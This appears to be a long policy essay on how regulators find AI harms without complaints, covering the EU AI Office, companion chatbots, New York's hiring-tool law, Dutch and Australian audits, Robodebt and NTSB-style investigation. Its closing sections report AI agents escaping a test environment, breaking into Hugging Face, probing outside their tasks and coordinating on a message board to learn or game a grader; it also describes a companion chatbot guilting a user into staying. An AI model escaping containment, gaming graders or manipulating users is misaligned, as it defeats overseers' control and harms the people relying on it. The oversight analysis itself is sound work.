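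Most people can't formally complain to the AI Office about a model. Its general complaints tool covers AI systems but not breaches of model developers' duties under Articles 53 to 55. Only *downstream providers*, companies that build products on someone else's model, can lodge a complaint about those. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* explains why few may do so. The complainant must give its name, the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and the supplier can read the file when defending itself. A company that depends on a supplier's model therefore has good reason not to complain. People who work with a developer can report anonymously, but only if they know about the problem.

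A qualified alert requires a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). With 60 members, that means 31 votes, so an expert who spots something alarming has to persuade 30 colleagues, most of whom have other full-time jobs. The majority rule guards against alerts based on one person's theory, but it will also slow down warnings about an AI agent that is already out of control. Even after an alert, the AI Office "may" use its powers but doesn't have to.

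The Commission had announced no qualified alert by early December 2026, but the law doesn't require it to publish alerts, so there may have been a confidential one. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts for a year, until its own powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so nobody could have sent an alert for ten of those twelve months.

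The panel has influenced the Office in less formal ways. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October about AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. Punto Informatico reports that the Office followed the experts' advice in its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting can't have prompted the August letters, which went out more than six weeks earlier. The panel can also give the Commission reasons to send a request for information and ask it to do so, which is quicker than voting on an alert.

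### One chatbot and no complainant

For example, a 45-year-old man who lives alone might talk for six hours a day to a companion chatbot, an app that plays the part of a friend or partner. When he tries to log off, it tells him how lonely it will be. He stops seeing his friends and pays for a more expensive subscription. He enjoys the app and would be annoyed if anyone took it away. His sister is worried, but she blames his divorce.

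| Body | What happens to the case |
|---|---|
| Most courts | Nobody sues, so nothing happens |
| India's higher courts | A judge could act on a news report, but there isn't one |
| UK Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | The app's maker is outside the remit, and nobody has complained |
| European Ombudsman | The app's maker is outside the remit |
| Data protection authority | It could investigate how the app uses his personal data |
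| AI Office | It could investigate if the app's maker also built the model, or if the app is part of a very large platform |
| National market surveillance authority | It could investigate most other companion apps |
| Federal Trade Commission | It could question the industry or investigate the maker |
| Ofcom | His dependency falls outside its main duties for adults |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta has made no decision about a post or account, so there is nothing to review |

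The UK's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, did not cover every chatbot. Ofcom says a chatbot falls under the Act if users can share its content with each other, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A one-to-one companion that does none of these things was left out. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. That would help if a chatbot encouraged suicide, which is a crime, but it would not help the 45-year-old man, because a chatbot that says it will be lonely breaks no criminal law.

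In the EU, which regulator is responsible for an AI app depends on who built its model. The AI Office is responsible if the app's maker trained the model, and a national authority usually is if the maker uses another company's. Two people with the same problem could therefore fall under different regulators, and a company could change its regulator by switching from its own model to another company's.

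Either regulator would still need a rule that the app might have broken. The AI Act bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and authorities have enforced those bans since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The ban on manipulation applies only if the technique impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers age, disability and a person's social or economic situation, and loneliness doesn't fit that list well. The app's parting messages look like manipulation, but his affection for it doesn't, so a regulator would have to show that the messages, and not the divorce, kept him on the app for six hours a day.

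Data protection authorities face fewer obstacles. The man tells the app about his health and his love life, and the GDPR gives such information extra protection. Italy's authority blocked the companion app Replika in 2023, citing press reports and its own tests. Under the GDPR, an authority can ask whether the company had a legal basis for using the data and whether it assessed the risks, but it can't rule that the app is bad for him. If the company's paperwork were in order, the inquiry could end without changing the six hours a day he spends on the app.

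The FTC's authority over unfair and deceptive practices is closer to the harm itself. In September 2025 it used section 6(b) to question seven companies about companion chatbots, focusing on children and teenagers. It could send similar orders about adults. The most useful questions would be how many users spend more than, say, four hours a day with the app, and what the app does when they try to leave. The company could answer from its logs without anyone reading conversations, and its answer would show whether the man is one of 50 such users or one of 500,000, which no complaint could show.

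Lawmakers can widen a remit quickly when a harm is easy to see. After a public scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, the EU banned AI systems that create such images of people without their consent. On 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). It used its powers under a different law, the Digital Services Act, so it didn't have to wait for evidence against any single app. Chatbot dependency has produced no comparable images for the press to publish. Because remits tend to follow public attention, they miss some of the same harms that complaints miss.

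### Super-complaints and actions by associations

Some laws let an organisation complain when no victim has come forward. In the UK, designated consumer groups can send the Competition and Markets Authority a *super-complaint* about a feature of a market that significantly harms consumers, and the authority must respond within 90 days. Citizens Advice used this route in 2018 to complain that companies charged loyal customers more for services such as broadband, home insurance and mortgages. It estimated that these customers overpaid by about £4 billion a year in total. Many of them didn't know that new customers paid less. The Online Safety Act provides for similar complaints to Ofcom.

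Article 80(2) of the GDPR allows EU countries to let associations complain or sue over data protection without a mandate from any affected person. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German consumer association could sue Meta without such a mandate and without first identifying an individual victim. Many countries haven't adopted this option. The UK government reviewed whether to adopt it in 2021 and decided against it.

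These routes alert an authority to a possible harm and, where the law requires it, oblige the authority to respond, but they don't widen its remit. A super-complaint to Ofcom about the companion app would fail for the same reason as Ofcom's own inquiry. The association also has to discover the harm. Citizens Advice could compare published prices, but a group concerned about companion apps would have to test them as a user or persuade people to donate their chat histories.

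### Choosing what to investigate

A body that meets every legal condition for opening an inquiry still has to decide to open one. In *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement* (2024), Brook and Cseres study competition authorities in Europe and argue that legal scholars have paid too little attention to how authorities choose their cases.

Complaints have an advantage when an authority chooses its cases. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority has to handle each complaint, and the complainant can go to court if three months pass without news of its progress. Nobody can sue over an inquiry that the authority never opened. Suppose an authority can complete 200 cases a year and receives 180 complaints, which leaves room for 20 cases of its own choosing. If complaints rise by 10%, to 198, it has room for only two. Its own-motion work has fallen by 90%, although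 its staff are as busy as before and its annual report may look better.

The AI Act gives other authorities a similar priority over outsiders. If a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the Office must say within four months whether it will use its powers, and explain why if it won't. A researcher who emails the same facts has no such guarantee, so it makes sense for them to convince a national authority first.

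The AI Office has a small staff for its job. Before its enforcement powers began, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The two figures may not cover exactly the same jobs, but the gap is large. Those 40 people also cover risks as different as biological weapons and loss of control, so a formal case against OpenAI and Anthropic would probably leave them much less time for harms that haven't made the news.

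An authority could protect inquiries that don't begin with a complaint by reserving a fixed share of its staff for them, say 15%, however many complaints it receives. Some complainants would then wait longer and notice the delay, while the people who benefited from these inquiries probably wouldn't know they had.

### Fishing expeditions, due process and political targeting

Companies object that a body with own-motion powers can demand their records in the hope of finding something wrong. In 1924 the US Supreme Court sided with tobacco companies against the FTC, and Justice Holmes condemned "fishing expeditions into private papers". The Court had changed its view by 1950, when it ruled in *United States v. Morton Salt* on reports that the FTC had ordered under section 6. It held that an agency may investigate "just because it wants assurance" that nobody is breaking the law. The demand must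 lie within the agency's authority, be reasonably specific, and seek relevant information.

The 1950 rule suits hidden harms much better. If a regulator had to suspect a particular breach before asking any questions, it could never look for harms that have left no trace outside the company. The reasonable compromise is to require stronger grounds for more intrusive measures, as the AI Act roughly does. The Office can ask questions on its own initiative, but it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it opens a formal investigation. To inspect premises, it must also get a judge's approval where national law requires one. Officials may use what they collect only for the purposes of the AI Act. This protects companies from a search for unrelated offences, but officials may be unable to act on evidence of other wrongs.

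Due process is a more serious worry. When someone complains, two sides argue and a third party decides. In an own-motion case, the same body picks the target, gathers the evidence and reaches the verdict, and it may be reluctant to admit that it chose badly. The Indian stray dog case shows the risk. On 11 August 2025, after hearing mainly from the government, two judges ordered the authorities to move Delhi's strays into shelters. Eleven days later, a larger bench ruled that most of the dogs could return to the streets once vets had sterilised and vaccinated them.

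The AI Act protects companies through procedural rights. Before finding that a company's AI system breaks the rules, the Office must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. Model developers also have a right to be heard before most decisions, and the Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. These rights apply after the Office has chosen which company to investigate, so they do little for a company that thinks the choice was unfair.

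President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. The August requests are evidence against that, since they went to companies on three continents. The later questions went only to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both publicly admitted break-ins. That is an obvious reason to start with them, but Virkkunen has also cited incidents at Google DeepMind and Meta. The Commission would have a stronger case if it explained why those two companies have not received the same questions. Until it does, they could conclude that disclosing less attracts less trouble.

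Political abuse is a risk elsewhere too, because a regulator with a wide remit and no need for a complaint can be used against the researchers who uncover harms. In August 2025 a US federal judge blocked an FTC demand for documents from Media Matters, a left-leaning group that had published critical research on X. She found that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

Choosing some targets at random would partly protect a regulator from the charge that it singles companies out. The US tax authority audits a random sample of tax returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, and nobody in the sample can say that an official picked them. An AI regulator could draw ten companion apps at random each year and demand the same usage figures from each. Ten apps would give only a rough estimate, but the regulator would measure how common a harm is among apps that nobody had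 complained about.

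## What inquiries without a complaint have found and missed

Few regulators have picked AI systems at random, but several have examined them without waiting for a complaint. In New York, two public bodies examined the same companies, so anyone can compare their findings.

### The same 32 companies, reviewed twice

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, or employees up for promotion. An employer that relies heavily on such a tool must have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can look for violations on its own initiative, but mostly waited for complaints.

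In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of New York City's Local Law 144. The city had received two complaints, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff also made 12 test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline. Operators sent three calls to the right department and eight to the state's labour department, and told one caller to take the matter up with the employer.

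Misdirected calls can't explain so few complaints. If three-quarters of callers were misdirected, the two complaints received would represent about eight attempts in a city with millions of workers. Most applicants probably never knew that software had ranked them. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers in which researchers found only 12 legally required notices.

The city had also reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

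| Method | Who it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | Every employer under the law, for two years | 2 complaints |
| The city's review | 32 companies | 1 problem |
| The Comptroller's review | The same 32 companies | At least 17 potential violations |

This is the best comparison available because both reviews covered the same companies under the same law. The number of violations present was roughly the same, so the gap between the city's one finding and the Comptroller's 17 comes almost entirely from how well the reviewers recognised violations. If all 17 were real, the city caught about 6% of them. A ratio of 17 to one is an upper limit on the gap, since nobody has confirmed the 17, and the Comptroller's staff went second and had a reason to look hard. A company may also have had several violations, so the figures don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

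Inquiries without a complaint added little when New York City conducted them badly. The city had a workbook for such inquiries and a technology office it could have asked for help, but used neither, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Complaints would not have filled the gap, because an applicant can see that an employer has posted an audit but not that the auditor had a financial tie to the employer.

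Both reviews missed the employers that had posted nothing, because the 32 names came from lists of companies with published audits. Of the 267 employers in the Consumer Reports account, only 14 had posted an audit. Some of the others may not use a tool that the law covers, but the researchers suspected that companies with bad results withheld them, since publishing an audit that shows bias makes a lawsuit more likely. The law also doesn't require audits to check for age bias, so a hiring program that scores older applicants lower could pass even a perfect audit.

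The city agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to research why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations beyond complaints, citing limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance. The city was unlikely to have such evidence, because it had received two complaints and its review had overlooked most of the problems.

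The department has since gained a new commissioner and a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026). Staff with those skills could interpret bias audits properly if the city assigned them the work.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit examines how the Dutch government works and spends. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it checked nine algorithms in use against a list of basic requirements. It had drawn up the list with government organisations a year earlier, because the government had none. Some of the algorithms were simple, such as one that sends traffic fines to the right address. Others were used to help decide who got housing benefit or who was medically fit to drive.

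Three of the nine met every requirement. The police had a system to forecast where and when crime would happen, and did not check it for bias. The national identity data office could not verify for itself that its software judged the quality of passport photos correctly, which the auditors said could lead to discrimination. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

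No citizen could have complained about most of these faults. If the passport software rejected more photos of people with dark skin, each of them would have just taken another photo. But the auditors found missing safeguards, not people who had been harmed. A system without a bias check may still treat everyone fairly, so their findings are more like near misses than incidents. Even so, the minister responsible for digital government promised to work on the faults with the organisations concerned.

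The Court of Audit could examine only a small part of what the government used. By October 2024 it had counted 433 AI systems that the government was using or had tested, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). The nine it examined in 2022 would be about 2% of that list. The government had not properly assessed the dangers of about half of the 433 systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. The count may have been more valuable than the examination, because people can't inspect or complain about a system they don't know exists.

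### Chatbots that recommend two parties

The Dutch data protection authority tested products directly instead of reading documents. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, it compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online voting aids that match a user's views to the parties' positions. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the chatbots put one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases, whatever the user asked, and that one chatbot did so in over 80%.

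The two parties were the far-right PVV, at about 30%, and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA, at about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025). If a test spread its imaginary voters evenly over 15 parties, a good adviser would put one of any two given parties first in about 13% of cases. University of Amsterdam's *Don’t ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that some parties almost never came first, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

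A Christian Democrat whom a chatbot steered to GroenLinks-PvdA would have seen one plausible answer and had no reason to complain. The pattern appears only when someone asks the chatbot many times, giving it known political positions, and compares the answers. The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) reports the watchdog's view that the bias was not deliberate and resulted from how chatbots work. If so, a whistleblower or an internal email would not have revealed it either.

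The authority published its warning eight days before the vote, when it could still influence how people voted, which a complaint after the election could not have done. The test measured what the chatbots recommended, but not how many voters asked them or took the advice. D66, which the chatbots rarely suggested, won the most votes, so the advice evidently did not decide the election.

### Risk assessments that companies wrote themselves

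In 2025 Ofcom used the UK's Online Safety Act to demand the risk assessments that online services must write. These matter for AI because software chooses what most social media users see, and some platforms include chatbots. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) is based on 104 records. According to Katten's *New Year, New Risk Assessment*, 72 of the records concerned illegal content and 32 concerned harm to children, and together they ran to more than 10,000 pages.

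Ofcom told 11 platforms it had serious concerns, and all of them sent revised assessments or more information (*Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design*, 2026). Snapchat's new assessment commits it to a wider set of safety measures. Ofcom also found that 69 of the 104 records did not name the person responsible and that many gave little evidence for rating a risk as low, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. Users couldn't have complained about these faults because the documents weren't public.

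Ofcom asked only five providers to reconsider their risk ratings. The Molly Rose Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, argues in *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025) that Ofcom in effect accepted the rest. No platform had rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, and one major platform had rated itself low-risk for every harm it considered.

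The charity cites research in which more than a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had come across such content on six large sites in the previous week. That is a good reason to doubt a set of ratings without a single "high". The research doesn't show which platforms rated themselves wrongly, because a risk rating also depends on how many users a platform has and how it is designed. Ofcom could tell from reading the assessments whether each company's argument was complete, but not whether it was true. It could have settled the matter by testing the platforms with accounts set up as teenagers, as the Dutch authority did with imaginary voters.

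The review also did not prevent the scandal over sexualised images made with Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation into X over the chatbot in January 2026, when the images were already in the news. Mondaq's *Ofcom’s investigations into AI platforms* describes the investigation.

### Questions to four companion chatbot firms

On 16 October 2025 Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, sent legal notices to four companion chatbot firms, asking for figures as well as arguments about how they had protected children between July and September. It chose services popular with Australian children and says the choice did not signal concern about those four in particular.

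The firms' answers, published in eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, include how many user reports each firm received and how many it confirmed as breaches of its terms. The self-harm reports show a pattern when compared with the firms' safeguards. The report counts are worldwide, and the first column comes from eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17.

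| Service | Australian children who had ever used it | Confirmed self-harm reports, July–September 2025 | Models with no check of users' messages for self-harm | Staff responsible for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 5% | 642 | None | 37 |
| Chai | 1% | 28 | 22% | 6.5 |
| Chub AI | 0.4% | No figure | All | 0 |
| Nomi | 0.3% | 2 | 50% | 0 |

Character.AI had about five times as many young Australian users as Chai but 23 times as many reports, and about 17 times as many users as Nomi but 321 times as many reports. The exact ratios mean little, because Australian children may not be representative of the firms' users worldwide. Still, ranking the services by reports would have put Character.AI, the firm with the most safeguards, at the top of the list of problems. The most likely reason is that a firm with staff to read reports receives and confirms more of them.

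Chub AI has no figure because its terms of service did not mention self-harm, so reports about self-harm could not count as breaches. A regulator that asked only for the number of breaches would have learned nothing from the firm. eSafety also asked about safeguards, and learned that Chub AI did not check users' messages for self-harm on any of its models.

The survey helps to show how much the reports missed. Among children who had used an AI companion or assistant, 3% said it had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them or be bad for their body. eSafety estimates that about two million Australian children have used such systems, so 3% is roughly 60,000. The four firms together confirmed 672 self-harm reports worldwide in three months. The two numbers cover different products, periods and kinds of advice, but the gap is too large for user reports to be a good measure of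 the problem.

The notices led the firms to change their services before eSafety published anything. Character.AI introduced age checks and removed chat from its under-18 service in Australia, Chai restricted free access, and Nomi promised more age checks, according to eSafety. Chub AI blocked Australian visitors, which protects most children there. But the firm had earlier shown Australians who searched for some companions a message telling them to use a VPN, which hides a user's location. Anyone who followed that advice may still be using the app, and the regulator's next survey of Australian services would miss them.

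eSafety did not run technical tests or otherwise check the answers. Most of them were embarrassing, which makes them easier to believe, since a firm has little reason to invent a failing. The reassuring ones deserve more caution, such as Character.AI's statement that it checked users' messages on every model.

### Robodebt

Australian officials had already learned what can happen when an investigator relies on the people under investigation. From July 2016 the government ran an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments. Software compared the yearly income employers had reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people had reported to Centrelink, the welfare agency. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, often because they no longer had old payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the year and calculated a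 debt.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and received benefits for the other 13. Their income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count them as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits, when they had earned nothing, and would bill them for an overpayment that never happened.

Many people complained, and newspapers covered the story. In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australian government agencies, opened an own-motion investigation, and in April he published *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system*. He criticised confusing letters, poor planning and a lack of help for vulnerable people, and made eight recommendations. But he wrote that the debts were accurate based on the information the department had when it made its decision. He did not say whether the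 law allowed a debt based on an average.

The department improved its letters, and ministers and officials could now point to an independent report that had found faults in how the scheme ran but not in the scheme itself. The scheme continued for another two and a half years, until November 2019, when the government stopped basing debts on averaging alone. That month the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato had no proper legal basis. In 2021 the judge who approved a class-action settlement found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

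In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, explained why the Ombudsman had missed the central fault. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging of this kind was not consistent with social security law. The department did not give the Ombudsman that advice, but gave him newer advice from January 2017 that supported averaging as a last resort. The Commission found that the two departments involved had misled the Ombudsman's office. It recommended that department heads and staff have a legal duty to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman, and that a log be kept of the office's communications with departments during own-motion investigations.

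The Ombudsman had the authority to investigate, signs of a problem and the legal power to demand documents, but that power is of limited use to an investigator who doesn't know which documents exist. He could still have asked the simpler question of whether averaging was lawful, and taken his own legal advice on it. Tribunal members were already ruling in individual cases that it was not. The department did not appeal, and the rulings weren't published, so they didn't help anyone else.

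Robodebt is a good argument for keeping courts open, because a lawsuit ended the scheme after the own-motion inquiry had failed to. It is a weaker argument against unprompted inquiries, because this harm was not hidden. Hundreds of thousands of people received a letter with a sum of money on it. If victims had been unable to see the harm, Deanna Amato would not have sued, and the inquiry's reassuring report might have gone unchallenged.

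### Whether unprompted inspections reduce harm

None of these inquiries shows whether people were safer afterwards. The best evidence on that comes from workplace safety. Regulators usually inspect a workplace after an accident or a complaint, when its injury rate is unusually high and would probably fall anyway. Comparing injuries before and after such a visit therefore makes inspections look more effective than they are.

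Levine, Toffel and Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's safety regulator had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. The researchers compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. The researchers found no sign that inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

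The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims, so if inspections also made workers more likely to file claims, the true drop in injuries was larger than 9.4%. Even so, unprompted inspections did not prevent most injuries.

The result may not fully apply to AI. An inspector who sees a saw without a guard can order the company to fit one, knowing it will work. An official who finds that nobody checks a passport photo system for bias can order a check, but it may find nothing, or reveal a bias that is hard to remove. AI inspections could also do more good than workplace visits, because correcting one model corrects it for everyone who uses it. There seems to be no comparable experiment with AI systems. A regulator could run one cheaply by choosing at random which companies to question first, then comparing them with the others before questioning those too.

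### Looking where trouble seems likely

Six of the nine Dutch algorithms failed, but the rate among all the government's algorithms was probably lower, because the auditors chose the nine partly for their risk and their effect on citizens. Even if they had drawn the nine at random, a sample that small would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 93%. The New York sample probably understates the problem, since its 32 companies had at least published an audit.

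Choosing likely targets is sensible if the aim is to reduce harm. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, studied a US programme that allocated some safety inspections at random among workplaces with high injury rates. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years. They estimate that the regulator could have prevented more than twice as many by sending inspectors where a statistical model predicted the largest benefit. But they could estimate this only because the regulator had chosen some workplaces at random.

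A regulator can do both if it keeps the two groups apart when it counts. Suppose that it oversees 1,000 AI systems and suspects 100 of them. It examines 40 of the suspects and finds 20 faulty, then examines 40 drawn at random from the other 900 and finds two. Applying the combined rate of 22 in 80 to all 1,000 systems would give 275 faulty ones. The right calculation treats each group separately:

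100 × 20/40 + 900 × 2/40 = 50 + 45 = 95

Almost half of the faulty systems are in the group that nobody suspected. Inspectors who went only where they expected trouble would have found faults in half of the systems they checked, but would not have known about the other 45 faulty systems. The figure of 45 is rough because it rests on only two discoveries.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise every fault they come across, but the city's reviewers in New York missed some. A second team could recheck some of the 80 systems, as the Comptroller's staff rechecked the 32 companies. If the second team found that the first had caught only half the faults in each group, the estimate would double from 95 to 190.

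## Independent investigation of an incident once it is known

When an inspector finds a faulty system, someone has to work out why it failed and then look for the same cause elsewhere to find the cases that nobody noticed.

In March 1991 a United Airlines Boeing 737 rolled over and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated for 21 months but could not identify the cause. In 1994 a USAir 737 went down in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132 people. Two years later the crew of a third 737 had trouble with the rudder but landed safely, which gave investigators an intact aircraft and pilots who could describe what happened. Tests showed that a valve could jam and push the rudder the opposite way from the pilot's pedals. The NTSB named this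 as the probable cause of the Pittsburgh crash in 1999, and in 2001 it amended its report on Colorado Springs to match. US regulators later ordered airlines to replace the rudder controls.

Everybody knew about the two crashes from the day they happened. Nobody knew that thousands of other 737s carried the same fault.

Knowing the cause also helps investigators find similar problems elsewhere. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped through flaws in a test environment, so OpenAI should check its other environments for such flaws. Training had also sometimes rewarded the agents for probing systems outside their tasks, so other models trained that way may also do this.

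### How the NTSB works

Federal law requires the NTSB to investigate civil aircraft accidents, whether or not anyone complains. An accident means that someone died or was seriously hurt, or that the aircraft was substantially damaged. Operators must also notify the NTSB immediately of certain near misses, such as a flight control failure. The agency chooses which road crashes to investigate based on what it expects to learn from them.

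Its investigators can enter the site, take the wreckage and recorders, and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence. The operator must preserve wreckage and records. The investigation takes priority over other agencies' inquiries unless the attorney general concludes that someone probably caused the accident on purpose.

The NTSB also lets engineers from the airlines and manufacturers involved help with the technical work, because few others know the equipment as well. It excludes the companies' lawyers and insurers, and it can expel a company that breaks the rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after Tesla published its own account of the crash during the investigation.

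An NTSB investigation ends with a statement of probable cause and a set of recommendations. The NTSB can't fine anyone, and Congress has barred the use of the agency's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so witnesses and companies have less reason to withhold information. The agency publishes the evidence along with its conclusions, usually after one to two years.

Nobody has to follow the NTSB's recommendations. After a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the agency asked six carmakers to stop drivers from using driver assistance on roads it wasn't designed for. By February 2020, all but Tesla had replied. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation* that in July 2026 the agency's chair was still urging Congress to pass aviation reforms and resolve a months-long standoff over competing measures.

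The method also works on AI. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Pedestrians whom these cars had narrowly missed could not have known about these flaws.

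### Coroners

In England and Wales a coroner must investigate a death if there is reason to suspect that it was violent or unnatural, that its cause is unknown, or that the person died in state detention. Suspected suicides are therefore officially investigated even if the family blames nobody. The coroner establishes who died, and when, where and how. The law forbids conclusions that appear to decide civil liability, or the criminal liability of a named person. If the evidence reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must write to whoever could reduce it, and the recipient has 56 days to reply.

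Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017. According to evidence at her inquest, she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 posts on Instagram in her last six months, 2,100 of them about suicide, self-harm or depression. In 2022 the coroner concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content. He found that algorithms had supplied some of the material without her asking for it, and sent his concerns to Meta, Pinterest, Snapchat, Twitter and the government.

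That inquest concerned software that selects posts. A chatbot's part in a death is easier to miss, because the evidence is a private conversation in an account that perhaps only the dead person could open. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, found his exchanges with ChatGPT by searching his phone. If nobody looks for such conversations, the coroner will record a suicide and nothing about AI. Ofcom can demand data about a dead child on a coroner's behalf, but only from services that the Online Safety Act covers, and the Act may not cover one-to-one chatbots.

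Coroners also investigate one death at a time. Someone has to compare many reports to see that the same product keeps appearing. The bromide patient survived, so his case would never have reached a coroner.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had an equivalent of the NTSB for computer security, the Cyber Safety Review Board. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, with members from government and industry. It could not compel anyone to supply evidence, and its members had other jobs.

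Its best work was an April 2024 report on Chinese hackers who had read senior US officials' email through Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft had announced in September 2023 that it had probably worked out how the hackers obtained a crucial digital key. The board found that Microsoft had no evidence for this explanation and still didn't know how the hackers got the key. Microsoft corrected its statement in March 2024, after the board questioned it repeatedly. Without outside investigators, other cloud companies might have spent years guarding against the wrong fault.

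In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the members of the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, which never finished its review of Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 18 months later, no US body had the job of investigating.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI chose its own outside investigators. It engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of the intrusion, and it invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt did this work over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, six days in total, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They could study the agents' logs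 only in OpenAI's offices, according to a New York Times story carried by The Indian Express.

The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI supplied more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Investigators who depend on a company for evidence can't easily tell what it has left out, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman discovered with Robodebt. To check for omissions, Wijk and colleagues drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them.

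On its second visit, the team had about 285 transcripts. Of the 100 messages, 15 concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could find the author of only three. OpenAI ran a larger check, estimated that the transcripts held about 30% of the relevant activity, and then provided a much fuller set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the team traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and found the likely author of six more. If the team had stopped after two visits, it would have published an account based on less than a third of the activity.

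The inquiry found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic grader worked, whereas news reports had described a theft of test answers. Most of the agents believed that the grader would reject a correct answer obtained by cheating, though OpenAI had never switched on such a check. An AI classified 100 agents that joined at the peak, and found that about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the grader and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't have time to inspect those labels closely, and the two motives overlap. But the distinction matters for prevention, since hiding the answers would not have stopped an agent that already had one.

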